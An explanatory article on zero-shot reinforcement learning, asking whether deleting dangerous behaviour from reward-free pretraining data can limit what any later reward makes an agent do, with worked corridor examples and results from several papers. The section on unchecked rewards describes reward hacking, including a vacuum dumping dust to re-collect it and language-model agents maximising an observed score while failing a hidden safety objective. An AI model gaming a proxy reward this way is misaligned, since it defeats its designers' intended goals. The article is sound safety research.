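# Choosing reward-free pretraining data to limit what any reward can make an agent do

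## What is an agent that receives its reward only when it is used?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by collecting reward. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The state then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state is its position, its remaining charge and how full its dust bin is, and the actions are driving, turning, sucking and emptying the bin. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, and learning means finding a policy that brings in a lot of reward.

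Reward arrives over time, so "a lot" of reward is usually measured by the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knows the best policy's values needs no other information to act optimally, because it can take the highest-valued action in every state.

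*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) notes that agents learning by trial and error typically need billions of interactions to solve hard problems, which is feasible in a simulated game but not in a living room. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by using a fixed log of earlier experience. The maker of the vacuum cleaner might have a year of driving records from ten thousand homes, and an offline learner could study those without any new driving.

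### Leaving the reward out

In ordinary offline learning, each record contains a state, an action, the next state and a reward. Reward-free data omits the reward, so it shows what happened when a machine acted but not whether the action was good.

In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) precisely define the problem of learning from such records alone. The agent receives a fixed set of reward-free transitions and computes from them a compact representation of the environment. Later, someone specifies a reward function, either as a formula or as a sample of states with rewards attached (10,000 states in most of their tests). The agent must then return a good policy immediately, using only elementary computation, with no further learning or planning. They compare its performance with that of an ordinary offline learner that had the same data with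 the rewards filled in.

An agent that receives its reward only when it is used is a zero-shot agent. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the name "behavioural foundation model". *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the 2023 problem statement as still the most popular one in the field.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason than speed for the ban on learning and planning. Fine-tuning and planning both produce policies that the learned representation did not already contain. A zero-shot agent only uses the reward to select from a set of policies fixed during pretraining.

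A crude way to build such an agent is to list every possible reward function up to some precision and train a policy for each. Touati and colleagues mention this approach but reject it because the list is impossibly long. Practical methods take advantage of the overlap between tasks. For example, a robot that can get from the hall to the kitchen and from the kitchen to the study has most of what it needs to get from the hall to the study.

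### The forward-backward representation

The leading method of this kind is the forward-backward (FB) representation, which Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced and which Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, have since put to work on a real humanoid robot. It begins with a question that involves no reward. If the robot takes action a in state s and then follows a certain policy, where will it spend its time? The answer is the successor measure, the expected discounted time in each future state s′:

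M(s, a, s′) = Pr(s₁ = s′) + γ Pr(s₂ = s′) + γ² Pr(s₃ = s′) + …

Here s₁ is the state after one step, s₂ is the state after two steps, and so on. Suppose the vacuum cleaner stands in the hall, its policy is to drive to the kitchen next door and stay there, and γ = 0.5. Then M is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 for the kitchen and 0 for every other room.

Now bring in a reward r. The value of the action is the reward of each state, weighted by the time spent there:

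Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′), summed over all states s′.

The value is 2 if the kitchen is worth 1, and −6 if it is worth −3. Computing the second value requires no new prediction about the robot, because all the information about how the world works is in M and all the information about what the user wants is in r.

This evaluates one policy. Finding the best policy for each reward is harder, since every policy has its own M. The FB method labels each policy with a list of d numbers, z, and splits the successor measure of that policy into two learned functions:

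M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) ρ(s′)

The factor ρ(s′) is the share of the data in which state s′ occurs. F, the forward part, summarises where the robot is heading; B, the backward part, summarises how a state can be reached. Each returns d numbers, and the raised T means: multiply them pair by pair and add up. Put this into the formula for Q, and the reward meets only B:

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ E[r(s′)B(s′)]

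The task vector is z = E[r(s)B(s)], where E stands for the average over the states in the data. It is a list of d numbers and is all the agent will ever know about the reward. The same list also labels the policy, which in each state takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. This quantity is then the value, under r, of the policy that maximises it. Since the policy already takes the best action by its own values, it cannot be improved and is therefore optimal.

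The definition is circular because F describes policies that F itself defines, so training has to update F repeatedly. Each step draws a recorded transition, a random vector z and an unrelated recorded state s′, then adjusts F and B so that the predicted time in s′ matches what the transition shows plus γ times the prediction from the next state. The data contain no rewards. The random vectors z stand in for them, which is why Di Ventura and colleagues class the method as "pseudo reward-free".

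Touati and Ollivier proved that if F and B fit exactly, the policy is optimal for every bounded reward function. If the fit is off by ε on average, the policy falls short of optimal by at most 3ε times the largest reward, divided by 1 − γ. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) showed in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact fit requires d to be at least as large as the number of state-action pairs, and that for any smaller d, the predicted values for some rewards can be wrong by any amount. Touati and colleagues used a d of only 50 or 100, yet their FB agents averaged 81% of the yardstick's score on thirteen simulated tasks, such as reaching points in a maze, walking, running and jumping. Common benchmark tasks are therefore mostly not among the rewards for which the predictions fail badly.

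The main alternative, successor features, starts from a list of state features that are chosen or learned separately. It predicts the discounted sum of those features instead of the time spent in each state. The agent then projects the reward onto the features (Ollivier, 2025, *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*). The result is exact only for rewards that are weighted sums of those features.

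### From a reward to a task vector

To see what the compression does, suppose the vacuum cleaner works in a flat whose four rooms form a ring: hall, kitchen, study and bedroom. At each step it can move one room clockwise or anticlockwise, or stay where it is, and its records cover the rooms equally. Let B give each room two numbers, its position on a circle: (1, 0) for the hall, (0, 1) for the kitchen, (−1, 0) for the study and (0, −1) for the bedroom. Touati and colleagues use the same kind of coordinates, the cosine and sine of each spot's angle, to show that two features are enough for reaching any single spot on a ring, however many spots it has.

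A user wants the robot in the kitchen and sets a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Averaging reward times B over the four rooms gives

z = ¼ × (0, 1) = (0, 0.25).

The robot stands in the hall, with γ = 0.5 as before. For this z, the best-fitting F is (0, 4) for moving clockwise, (2, 2) for staying one step and (1, −1) for moving anticlockwise. Multiplying each by z gives scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.25, so the robot drives clockwise, into the kitchen. The true values are 2, 1 and 0.5, so with two numbers per room the scores are the wrong size but still rank the actions correctly.

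Other rewards fare worse:

| Reward in hall, kitchen, study, bedroom | Task vector z | What the robot in the hall does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | (0, 0.25) | Drives to the kitchen and stays |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | (0, 0) | Has no preference: every action scores 0 |
| 0, 1, −1, 0 | (0.25, 0.25) | Rates staying in the hall as highly as going to the kitchen |

In the last row, the user wrote down exactly what she meant, but the robot may still sit in the hall. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. Four numbers per room would fix this in the flat, but no list of practical length would fix it for every reward in a large environment.

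The same thing happens at full scale. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most current agents find z by least squares, and that the most common states dominate this fit. Where high-reward states are rare, the fit can assign high reward to states whose true reward is low. When Tu and colleagues changed only how z is computed, without changing the pretrained agents, scores rose on 42 of 45 dense-reward tasks in a humanoid simulator.

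### Rewards that nobody has checked

In those cases the agent compressed a correct reward inaccurately. An agent can also capture a reward perfectly when the reward itself is misspecified, meaning that maximising it is not what its author wanted. If the vacuum cleaner is rewarded for every gram of dust it sucks up, for example, its best policy may be to empty the bin onto the carpet and start again. This behaviour is usually called "reward hacking", which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as maximising a proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective.

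The underlying problem, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), is that it is hard to write a reward function that perfectly captures the true objective. In earlier experiments, even reinforcement learning practitioners struggled to design rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, a simple game that *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) modifies for its testbed. The problem persists with capable agents. In the small grid environments of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), frontier language models scored high on the reward they could observe and poorly on a hidden safety objective, and further reinforcement learning raised the observed score without improving the hidden one.

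In ordinary reinforcement learning, the trainer knows the reward and watches the policy develop, so they have a chance to notice unwanted behavior before deployment. The trainer of a zero-shot agent has no such chance, because training ends before the user writes the reward. The user then receives a policy as soon as the agent has computed an average.

Plain FB pretraining also contains nothing that marks some rewards as acceptable and others as not. Touati and Ollivier draw their practice vectors z from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Since z is an average of r times B, reversing the sign of a reward reverses the sign of z, so the agent practises each task and its exact opposite equally often. Their handling of forbidden states shows how little separates the two. To send an agent to a goal while keeping it away from certain places, they set

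z = B(goal) − λ × (sum of B over the forbidden places),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In mazes and in the video game Ms. Pacman, the agents reached their goals and steered round the forbidden spots. Put a plus sign in place of the minus, and those spots become further goals. The optimality theorem covers both versions. A trainer can build fixed penalties into pretraining, as Li and colleagues did to keep their humanoid within its physical limits, but that protects only against what the trainer thought to penalise.

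Before any reward exists, the trainer fully controls only the data. Touati and colleagues list as a limitation that their agents will not cover tasks too different from the actions in the data, and this limitation may apply to harmful rewards as well as useful ones. The proposal is therefore to leave dangerous behaviour out of the reward-free data. If the agent can act only in ways its data contain, then no later reward can make it behave dangerously, whether the reward's author made a mistake or meant harm.

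## Why would missing data limit every reward at once?

The case for leaving dangerous behaviour out of the data rests on a very short proof. Its central quantity is the occupancy of a policy, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The support of the data is the set of state-action pairs with positive probability under the data distribution. A policy is support-restricted if its occupancy lies entirely within that set, so it only visits state-action pairs that could appear in the data.

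Let H be a set of harmful pairs, such as driving forward at the top of the stairs. Suppose that H has zero probability under the data and that the agent answers every reward with a support-restricted policy. Then no reward can make the agent spend any time in H, because such a policy spends time only in pairs that lie in the support, and no pair from H does.

The proof doesn't use the reward, so its conclusion holds even if the person who writes the reward is careless or malicious, or multiplies it by a million. Discounting doesn't weaken the conclusion either, because every step has some positive weight in the occupancy. If harmful actions have an occupancy of exactly zero, the agent never takes one, however long it runs.

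For the same reason, the limit also holds for objectives that cannot be written as a sum of rewards, such as spreading one's time as evenly as possible over everything there is to do. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) studies the class of objectives that are differentiable functions of the occupancy. The proof covers all of them, so a support-restricted agent told to explore as widely as it can will explore only what the data contain.

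Bagatella and colleagues' own agent, Soft FB, is not support-restricted, however. Ordinary FB may return only deterministic policies, and with one state and two actions such a policy can never split its time evenly between the actions. Soft FB therefore picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, where the value includes a bonus for randomness. Because an exponential is never zero, every action keeps some probability in every state, including actions absent from the data, unless the user turns the randomness off completely. They proved that, with an exact fit, some Soft FB policy comes arbitrarily close to the best of all policies, including harmful ones, for any such objective.

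### A corridor and a ledge

A world with four states illustrates the argument. A robot begins at the start and can only drive into a corridor. There it can turn left, to the goal, or right, over a ledge. It cannot leave either place. The discount factor is 0.9. The data contain many runs, and the robot turned left in all of them.

The support then consists of three pairs: driving on at the start, turning left in the corridor and staying at the goal. The harmful set H consists of turning right in the corridor and staying below the ledge.

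A user now sets a reward of 1 for every step the robot ends at the ledge, including steps where it was already there. An unrestricted agent that knows this world arrives on its second step and collects a discounted reward of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. It spends 90% of its discounted time in H. A support-restricted agent turns left, collects 0 and spends no time in H.

| Reward per step at the goal, at the ledge | Unrestricted agent | Support-restricted agent |
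|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Turns left, return 9 | Turns left, return 9 |
| 0, 1 | Turns right, return 9 | Turns left, return 0 |
| −1, 0 | Turns right, return 0 | Turns left, return −9 |

The reward in the last row is misspecified. Perhaps the user wanted less noise at the goal and wrote a penalty for being there, without thinking about the ledge. The unrestricted agent goes over the ledge because that is the only place it can go without a penalty. The restricted agent goes to the goal and takes the penalty. These data leave it only one policy, so it does the same thing for every reward. If the robot could also wait at the start, and the data included runs where it waited, the restricted agent would wait and get a reward of 0.

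### Ignorance and constraint

The right-hand column of the table assumes that the agent is support-restricted. Deleting the ledge from the data is not enough to ensure this, because the agent may only end up not knowing the reward at the ledge or how to get there.

An FB agent's task vector z is an average over states from the data. None of those states is the ledge, so a reward for the ledge is 0 at every state in the average, and z is a list of zeros. Every action then scores 0, including both the left and right turns. What the robot does in the corridor depends on how the program breaks ties, and it could still go to the ledge.

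This kind of ignorance is also easy to remove. In their maze tasks, Touati and colleagues set z = B(goal) directly, without using reward samples. A user can put the ledge in place of the goal, and the network will return some list of numbers, as it does for any input. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* has the agent look for its reward by trial and error, using the pretrained model's policies to explore. Such an agent could go over the ledge once and learn that doing so is rewarded.

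FB scales its prediction of the time spent in a state by that state's share of the data, so it predicts zero time on the ledge, which is absent from the data. But the way to the ledge is a right turn in the corridor, and the data do not show what that turn leads to, so FB's score for the turn is a guess that may be high.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error and work out exactly what the guess is for a simple learner. The learner keeps a table of action values and corrects an entry whenever that action appears in the data. The right turn never appears, so its entry keeps its initial value. With a reward of 1 at the goal, a left turn from the corridor is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the robot turns left if the table began at 0 but right if it began at 20. With the penalty of −1 at the goal, a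 left turn is worth −10, so even if the table began at 0, the robot turns right and goes over a ledge that appears in neither its data nor its reward.

A neural network estimates values for actions missing from the data by extrapolating, and choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select overestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues trained an agent on a million steps of data from an expert controlling a simulated one-legged hopper. The agent soon preferred actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Zero-shot agents have the same problem, according to *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), because the policy for a new reward visits different states and takes different actions from those in the data.

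The proof requires a rule that forbids unrecorded actions, and Fujimoto and colleagues introduced one. Their "batch-constrained" learner looks for the highest value only among the actions that the data show in the current state. In the corridor, it can therefore choose only the left turn, whatever the reward and the table's initial values.

They wanted accurate value estimates rather than safety. They proved that, in a deterministic environment, the data give a policy's exact value for every reward function if and only if the policy takes only actions that the data record for the states it visits. So the policies we can reliably evaluate from the data are the same ones that cannot enter H.

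Ollivier's analysis of zero-shot agents contains a softer rule with the same effect. His policies start from a reference policy π₀, typically the one that collected the data, and reweight its actions:

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / T)

The temperature T sets how strongly the values count. An action to which π₀ gives probability 0 keeps probability 0, whatever the reward does to Q. Soft FB also uses exponentials, but it starts from equal weights for all actions, so it leaves the support. Ollivier adopted his formula partly because it makes the mathematics tractable and partly because a policy that depends only on old data should stay close to that data. He did not propose it as a defence against harmful rewards.

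Ignorance limits an agent only until it gets the missing information, whether from a user, an exploratory run or a lucky extrapolation. Even before then, ignorance does not steer the robot away from the ledge. A constraint does not depend on what the agent knows, so a batch-constrained robot with a perfect map of the ledge still turns left. The constraint fails if someone switches it off or if the program misjudges which actions the data contain. Misjudgment is a real risk with continuous controls such as motor torques, because no action ever recurs exactly and the program has to estimate what counts as recorded.

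So a trainer who deletes the ledge from the data has bought only ignorance. The constraint has to come from the learning algorithm.

### Pessimism as a hidden constraint

Some algorithms constrain an agent even though nobody wrote a constraint. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why offline agents often behave well even when trained on the wrong reward. Many such agents are pessimistic, meaning that they assign low value to actions or outcomes missing from the data to guard against extrapolation error. Li and colleagues proved that enough pessimism has the same effect as adding a constraint to the problem the programmer posed.

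Let c(s, a) be a cost of 1 for every pair outside the support and 0 for every pair inside it. The problem is then:

maximise the expected return for the given reward, subject to an expected discounted cost of at most 0.

The cost is never negative, so only policies that never leave the support qualify. The solution is the best support-restricted policy for that reward. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem, according to their Proposition 1, although its program contains no such cost.

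A pessimistic algorithm has no rewards for unrecorded state-action pairs, so it looks for a policy that does nearly as well as any well-covered alternative under every reward function that agrees with the given one on the data. Some of those functions assign a very low reward, −R, to everything outside the data, such as the given reward minus a large penalty for each unrecorded pair. A policy that often left the data would do badly under that penalty. Li and colleagues showed that nine existing algorithms find policies that do nearly as well as the well-covered alternatives under all these reward functions, and that R is larger when the algorithms' settings are more pessimistic.

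The formal version says how much pessimism is enough. For any δ above 0, it bounds the expected cost by

δ + κ(δ) + a term that vanishes as the dataset grows,

where κ(δ) is the most extra return that a policy could gain by overstepping the constraint by δ. The algorithm must guard against rewards as low as −R, with R = K/δ + 2, where K is an upper limit on κ.

In the corridor, a robot that turns right with probability p has an expected cost of 9p, and under the ledge reward it gains 9p. So κ(δ) = δ, and K = 9. If δ = 0.09 and there is plenty of data, the theorem limits the expected cost to 0.18, which corresponds to a 2% chance of turning right. To achieve this, the algorithm must guard against rewards of −102, although no real reward in this theory is below −1. Halving the risk to 1% roughly doubles the pessimism required.

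This theorem gives a small number where the one-line proof gave exactly zero, and the difference matters for an agent that runs for a long time. Suppose again that the robot can wait at the start and that the data show it waiting. One possible policy is to wait, set off with a chance of 1 in 500 at each step, and then turn right. Its expected discounted cost is just under 0.18, so the bound allows it, yet the robot is certain to go over the ledge eventually. The theorem limits harm within the agent's discounted horizon, which is tens of steps at γ = 0.9.

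Corollary 2 implies that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy stays within the data's support, the learned policy will with high probability visit only safe states. The people or programs that collected the data need not have behaved safely, since a trainer can filter out the unsafe states afterwards. Li and colleagues consider these assumptions mild by the standards of safe reinforcement learning research.

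The theorems hold for each reward in a large class, but they assume the agent is trained separately on each one. A zero-shot agent trains only once, so a single network would have to satisfy the constraint for every task vector. Plain FB pretraining contains no pessimism, so these results don't apply to it as it stands.

### Runs that stop too early

It may seem enough to check each action against the data just before taking it. That works only if the recorded runs are complete.

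Suppose that in a few runs the robot did turn right, and an operator stopped the recording as it went over the ledge. The trainer deletes everything that happened below the ledge but overlooks the turn. The data now contain a right turn in the corridor, so a one-step lookahead rule allows it. The robot then has to act in a state for which the data contain no actions.

Li and colleagues stress this point. In their small grid world with lava, every run that touched the lava ended early. An agent that copied the data failed, and a pessimistic agent succeeded. The constrained problem includes costs beyond the next step. Every step that can follow the right turn has a cost of 1, so the turn leads to an expected cost of 8.1, and no policy that takes it satisfies the constraint.

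Fujimoto and colleagues call a dataset "coherent" if every next state in it also appears as a state from which an action was recorded, unless the run ends there. If the data are coherent and include the start state, and the environment is deterministic, then checking step by step is enough, because each permitted action leads to a state that also has a permitted action. After a deletion, a trainer can restore coherence by also deleting every transition into a state with no recorded actions left, and repeating this until no such transitions remain. Sometimes the deletions reach the start state, in which case no support-restricted policy exists and the argument does not apply.

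This is harder when outcomes are random. If the corridor floor is slippery and the robot slides over the ledge on one left turn in a thousand, a dataset with 500 left turns has a 61% chance of containing no slides. The dataset would then look coherent, but a robot that follows it would still slide over the ledge on one left turn in a thousand.

A larger dataset would contain some slides. Deleting them as harmful would be a mistake, because the left turn would then look perfectly safe. Li and colleagues' theorems assume that next states occur in the data as often as they do in the world, and a filter that removes transitions for their bad outcomes breaks that assumption. To remove the slides and keep the guarantee, the trainer would have to delete every left turn, including the 999 in 1,000 that went well. In this corridor, that would leave the agent no way to reach the goal.

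### What has to be true

The protection therefore depends on five conditions:

- The harm is a set of state-action pairs, and the state includes whatever makes the action harmful. If the robot's sensors cannot tell the top of the stairs from a flat corridor, no dataset can contain driving forward in one and lack it in the other. Harms that consist in a sequence of innocent steps fall outside the argument.
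- The data give that set no probability, rather than a low one. Suppose the reference policy in Ollivier's formula turns right once in a thousand times. Under the ledge reward, a right turn is worth 10 and a left turn 0. At a temperature of 1, the formula raises the chance of turning right from 0.1% to 96%.
- At least one policy stays within the support from the start onwards, whatever chance does.
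- The agent answers every reward with such a policy. Pessimism can bring it close, for an agent trained on a known reward.
- The world still works as it did when someone recorded the data, and the agent starts in a state that the data cover.

Li and colleagues also assume that the rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the achievable return does not jump when the constraint loosens very slightly. They showed that such a jump cannot occur in tasks with a fixed number of steps.

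Data curation can ensure that the second condition holds, and careful deletion helps with the third. The fourth condition matters most, and it depends on the algorithm.

### A limit on rewards, not on actions

Zero-shot agents have another limit, which is easy to confuse with the limit from missing data. Like successor features, FB is exact only for rewards that are weighted sums of its features, here the numbers in B. These rewards make up the span of the features, and Touati and colleagues point out that the span has only d dimensions when there are d numbers per state. A reward for the ledge may well lie outside the span, but that should not be counted as protection.

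The corridor shows why it is not. Suppose the data now cover all four states equally, including the ledge, and the agent has a single feature, which is 1 at the goal and the ledge and 0 elsewhere. The least-squares fit turns a reward of 1 at the ledge into a reward of 0.5 at both the ledge and the goal, so the agent is indifferent between left and right. It turns a reward of 1 at the goal into the same fitted reward, so a harmless and correctly written reward can now send the robot over the ledge. If the data had never shown the right turn and a rule forbade unrecorded actions, the robot would have turned left for both rewards, even with this poor feature.

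Which rewards fall outside the span depends on how training went, not on which rewards are dangerous. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained features by having a network predict the features of later states. During training, the features of different states grew more alike, which shrinks the span. Adding a term that pushes them apart prevented this. Tu and colleagues accordingly list feature quality and data coverage as separate influences on how well a zero-shot policy performs.

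Some methods learn their features by predicting which states their own policies will reach. Jajoo and colleagues warn that when those policies choose actions missing from the data, the predictions are wrong, and these errors degrade the features too.

Researchers are also working to widen the span. Some add terms like the one from Jajoo and colleagues, and Ollivier mentions recent methods that encode the reward in stages, with finer features depending on coarser ones, which makes the encoding nonlinear. Each such improvement would reduce any safety that came from a narrow span. A limit on actions would remain, because an agent cannot take an action that its algorithm rules out, even if it encodes its reward perfectly.

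## Do trained agents keep to their data?

Plain FB takes the action with the highest score, even if that action does not occur in the data. Its score for an action deleted from the data is only a guess.

Training makes this worse. Each recorded transition from s to s′ pulls the successor measure M(s, a, s₊), the predicted time in a state s₊, towards

(1 if s′ is s₊, otherwise 0) + γ × M(s′, π(s′), s₊).

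The record supplies s, a and s′, but the action π(s′) comes from the agent's current policy for the task it is practising. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) traces the failure of plain FB to π(s′), because nothing restricts it to actions in the data. It may be an out-of-data action, one that never appears in the data for that state.

In the corridor, with a reward of 1 at the goal, the left turn is worth 10, so driving on from the start is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the network's estimate for the right turn is 20, training moves the value of driving on towards 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the error spreads to an action the data do record.

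Jeen and colleagues measured the overestimation in a simulated maze. FB predicted higher values as the dataset became smaller and less varied, but the resulting policies earned little reward. Deleting an action from the data therefore leaves it unmodelled but does not prevent the agent from taking it.

### A maze with the left tilts deleted

In the experiment closest to the proposal, Jeen and colleagues trained agents to slide a small weight through a maze by tilting it along two axes, with each tilt between −1 and 1. They removed every leftward tilt from a varied set of recorded transitions, so the remaining horizontal tilts lay between 0 and 1. The weight started in the upper left. The agents had to learn separate policies for two goals, and the remaining data contained enough information to reach both.

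They trained plain FB on these data for a million steps, along with a version that penalises high values for actions missing from the data. The best run with the penalty reached both goals, but even the best run of plain FB reached neither, because it overestimated the values of the deleted actions.

The first result is discouraging for a trainer who hopes to make an agent safe by deleting actions from its data. The agent still preferred the deleted actions, and the deletion ruined its performance on tasks that never needed them.

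The second result is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. Both goals lay where recorded actions lead, so the penalised agent could reach them while keeping to the data. Jeen and colleagues also measured whether the agents reached the goals, not how often they tilted left. A direct test of the protection would start the weight in the upper right, reward reaching the upper left, and count the left tilts.

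### Penalties on values and on measures

The penalty comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a pessimistic method for a single known reward. CQL adds this term to the usual training loss:

α × ( E[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, a)] )

The first average is over recorded states, and the sum inside it covers all actions, recorded or not. The second average is over recorded state-action pairs. The number α sets the weight of the penalty.

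The logarithm works as a soft maximum. Suppose the network assigns a value of 0 to the left turn, which is the recorded action, and 10 to the right turn. Then log(e⁰ + e¹⁰) is just over 10, and the penalty is about 10α. Training can shrink the penalty by lowering the right turn's value or raising the left turn's. If the values are swapped, the two terms nearly cancel and the penalty is close to 0. The penalty therefore affects out-of-data actions mainly when the network assigns them higher values than the recorded ones.

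CQL does this for one reward, whereas a zero-shot agent needs it for all of them. Jeen and colleagues substitute F(s, a, z)ᵀz for Q(s, a) and average over random task vectors as well:

α × ( E[log Σₐ exp F(s, a, z)ᵀz] − E[F(s, a, z)ᵀz] )

They call the result value-conservative FB, or VC-FB. This is the version that solved the maze.

Their second penalty replaces the last z with B(s₊), where s₊ is a random state from the data:

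α × ( E[log Σₐ exp F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊)] − E[F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊)] )

The product F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊) is the time the agent is predicted to spend in s₊, relative to that state's share of the data. Measure-conservative FB (MC-FB) lowers this product for actions outside the data, so the agent expects to spend less time in any state after taking one.

This second penalty relies on the assumption, stated by Jeen and colleagues, that rewards are never negative. If rewards can be negative, the penalty can backfire. With a reward of −1 at the goal, the left turn is worth −10. If the right turn leads nowhere, it is worth 0, so an MC-FB agent whose penalty works perfectly drives over the ledge. VC-FB avoids this problem because it lowers the value itself, both for a reward and for its opposite.

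Three practical choices also weaken both penalties as a safeguard:

- With continuous controls, no program can sum over all actions. Jeen and colleagues draw three random actions for each state and six from the current policy, so the penalty reaches an out-of-data action only if a draw lands near it.
- Fixed values of α gave fragile results, so they adjust α during training to meet a budget. While the average overestimate stays below 50, α stays close to 0. If the corridor makes up one state in 10,000, an overestimate of 1,000 there adds only 0.1 to that average.
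- The penalty acts only on the task vectors that the agent practises. When Jeen and colleagues restricted it to the tasks of reaching recorded states, most of the benefit disappeared. The average score was 108, against 148 for VC-FB and 99 for no penalty.

### Small, large and narrow datasets

Jeen and colleagues tested the penalties on two public collections of simulated robot data. One of them, ExORL, contains the records of programs that explored without a task. Jeen and colleagues used 17 tasks across four of its environments: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot, a robot arm and the maze. One exploring program sought out situations that it predicted badly, which produced the most varied data. Another learned a set of skills, and a third acted at random. The researchers drew 100,000 transitions from each dataset to imitate the small logs that real machines produce.

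D4RL is narrower because its data come mostly from agents that were learning one task, such as running forward. Jeen and colleagues used two of its simulated bodies, each with three datasets that mix clumsy, middling and expert behaviour in different proportions.

The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of outliers. CQL had the advantage of training on each task separately, with the rewards filled in.

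| Data | Plain FB | MC-FB | VC-FB | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExORL, 100,000 transitions | 99 | 136 | 148 | 128 |
| ExORL, full datasets | 256 | 271 | 267 | not reported |
| D4RL | 5 | 28 | 34 | 48 |

On the small ExORL datasets, MC-FB reached 137% of plain FB's score and VC-FB 150%. (These figures follow the paper's tables, which agree with each other, but its running text swaps the two.) Both variants beat CQL, although they were trained for every task at once. On the full datasets, the penalties made little difference. On D4RL, plain FB failed everywhere and reached only 10% of CQL's score, and the penalties closed much of the gap.

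Jeen and colleagues explain the pattern by coverage. A larger exploratory dataset is more likely to include the action that the policy prefers, so there is less to overestimate. But if a trainer deliberately deletes a behaviour, it stays missing however large the dataset is. With every right turn removed, for example, a dataset of ten million transitions contains no right turns, and neither does one of 100,000.

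A later comparison is less favourable to the penalties. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same code on ExORL data from twelve combinations of four exploring programs and three bodies. With 100,000 transitions, VC-FB scored higher than plain FB in nine of them. With the full datasets it scored lower in ten, though often by less than the spread between runs. Plain FB also predicted enormous times in some states and negative times in others, although a count of visits cannot be negative. MC-FB's penalty reduced these errors but did not remove them.

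### Learning only from recorded actions

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues therefore propose a method called BREEZE, which changes where the value of the next state comes from. Let μ(a | s) be the probability with which the people or programs behind the data took action a in state s. BREEZE learns

V(s, z) = the maximum of F(s, a, z)ᵀz over actions with μ(a | s) > 0.

In the corridor, this maximum covers only the left turn. The guess of 20 for the right turn no longer matters, and the value of driving on from the start stays at 9.

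BREEZE estimates the maximum without scoring any action outside the data. It fits V to the scores of recorded actions, using a loss that weights underestimates 99 times as heavily as overestimates of the same size, so V ends up near the highest of those scores.

The policy gets a similar treatment. BREEZE looks for the policy with the highest value among those within a fixed distance of μ. It measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/μ) over the actions that π takes. Setting the derivative of this constrained problem to zero gives

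π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) × exp(α × A(s, a, z)), where A(s, a, z) = F(s, a, z)ᵀz − V(s, z).

A is the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the best recorded one, and α now sets how much weight advantages get. The formula has the same structure as Ollivier's reweighted reference policy, so π is zero wherever μ is zero, and the formal argument about support applies to the exact formula.

### What a learned network adds

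In practice nobody knows μ. A program has only the recorded actions, so it has to train a network to produce similar ones. Such a network rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero.

How much harm this does depends on where a program applies the exponential. If it multiplies the network's probabilities by exp(A), a large reward can make an action nearly certain even when the network gave it only a tiny probability by mistake, just as it can with a rare action in Ollivier's formula. For example, if the network wrongly gives a right turn a probability of one in a million, a reward of 2 at the ledge would raise that probability to 99.8%.

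BREEZE avoids this multiplication. It trains a diffusion network, which generates actions by removing noise step by step, to reproduce the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(α × A). Actions outside the data receive no weight, however high their value, so the network can generate them only by imitating the data imperfectly.

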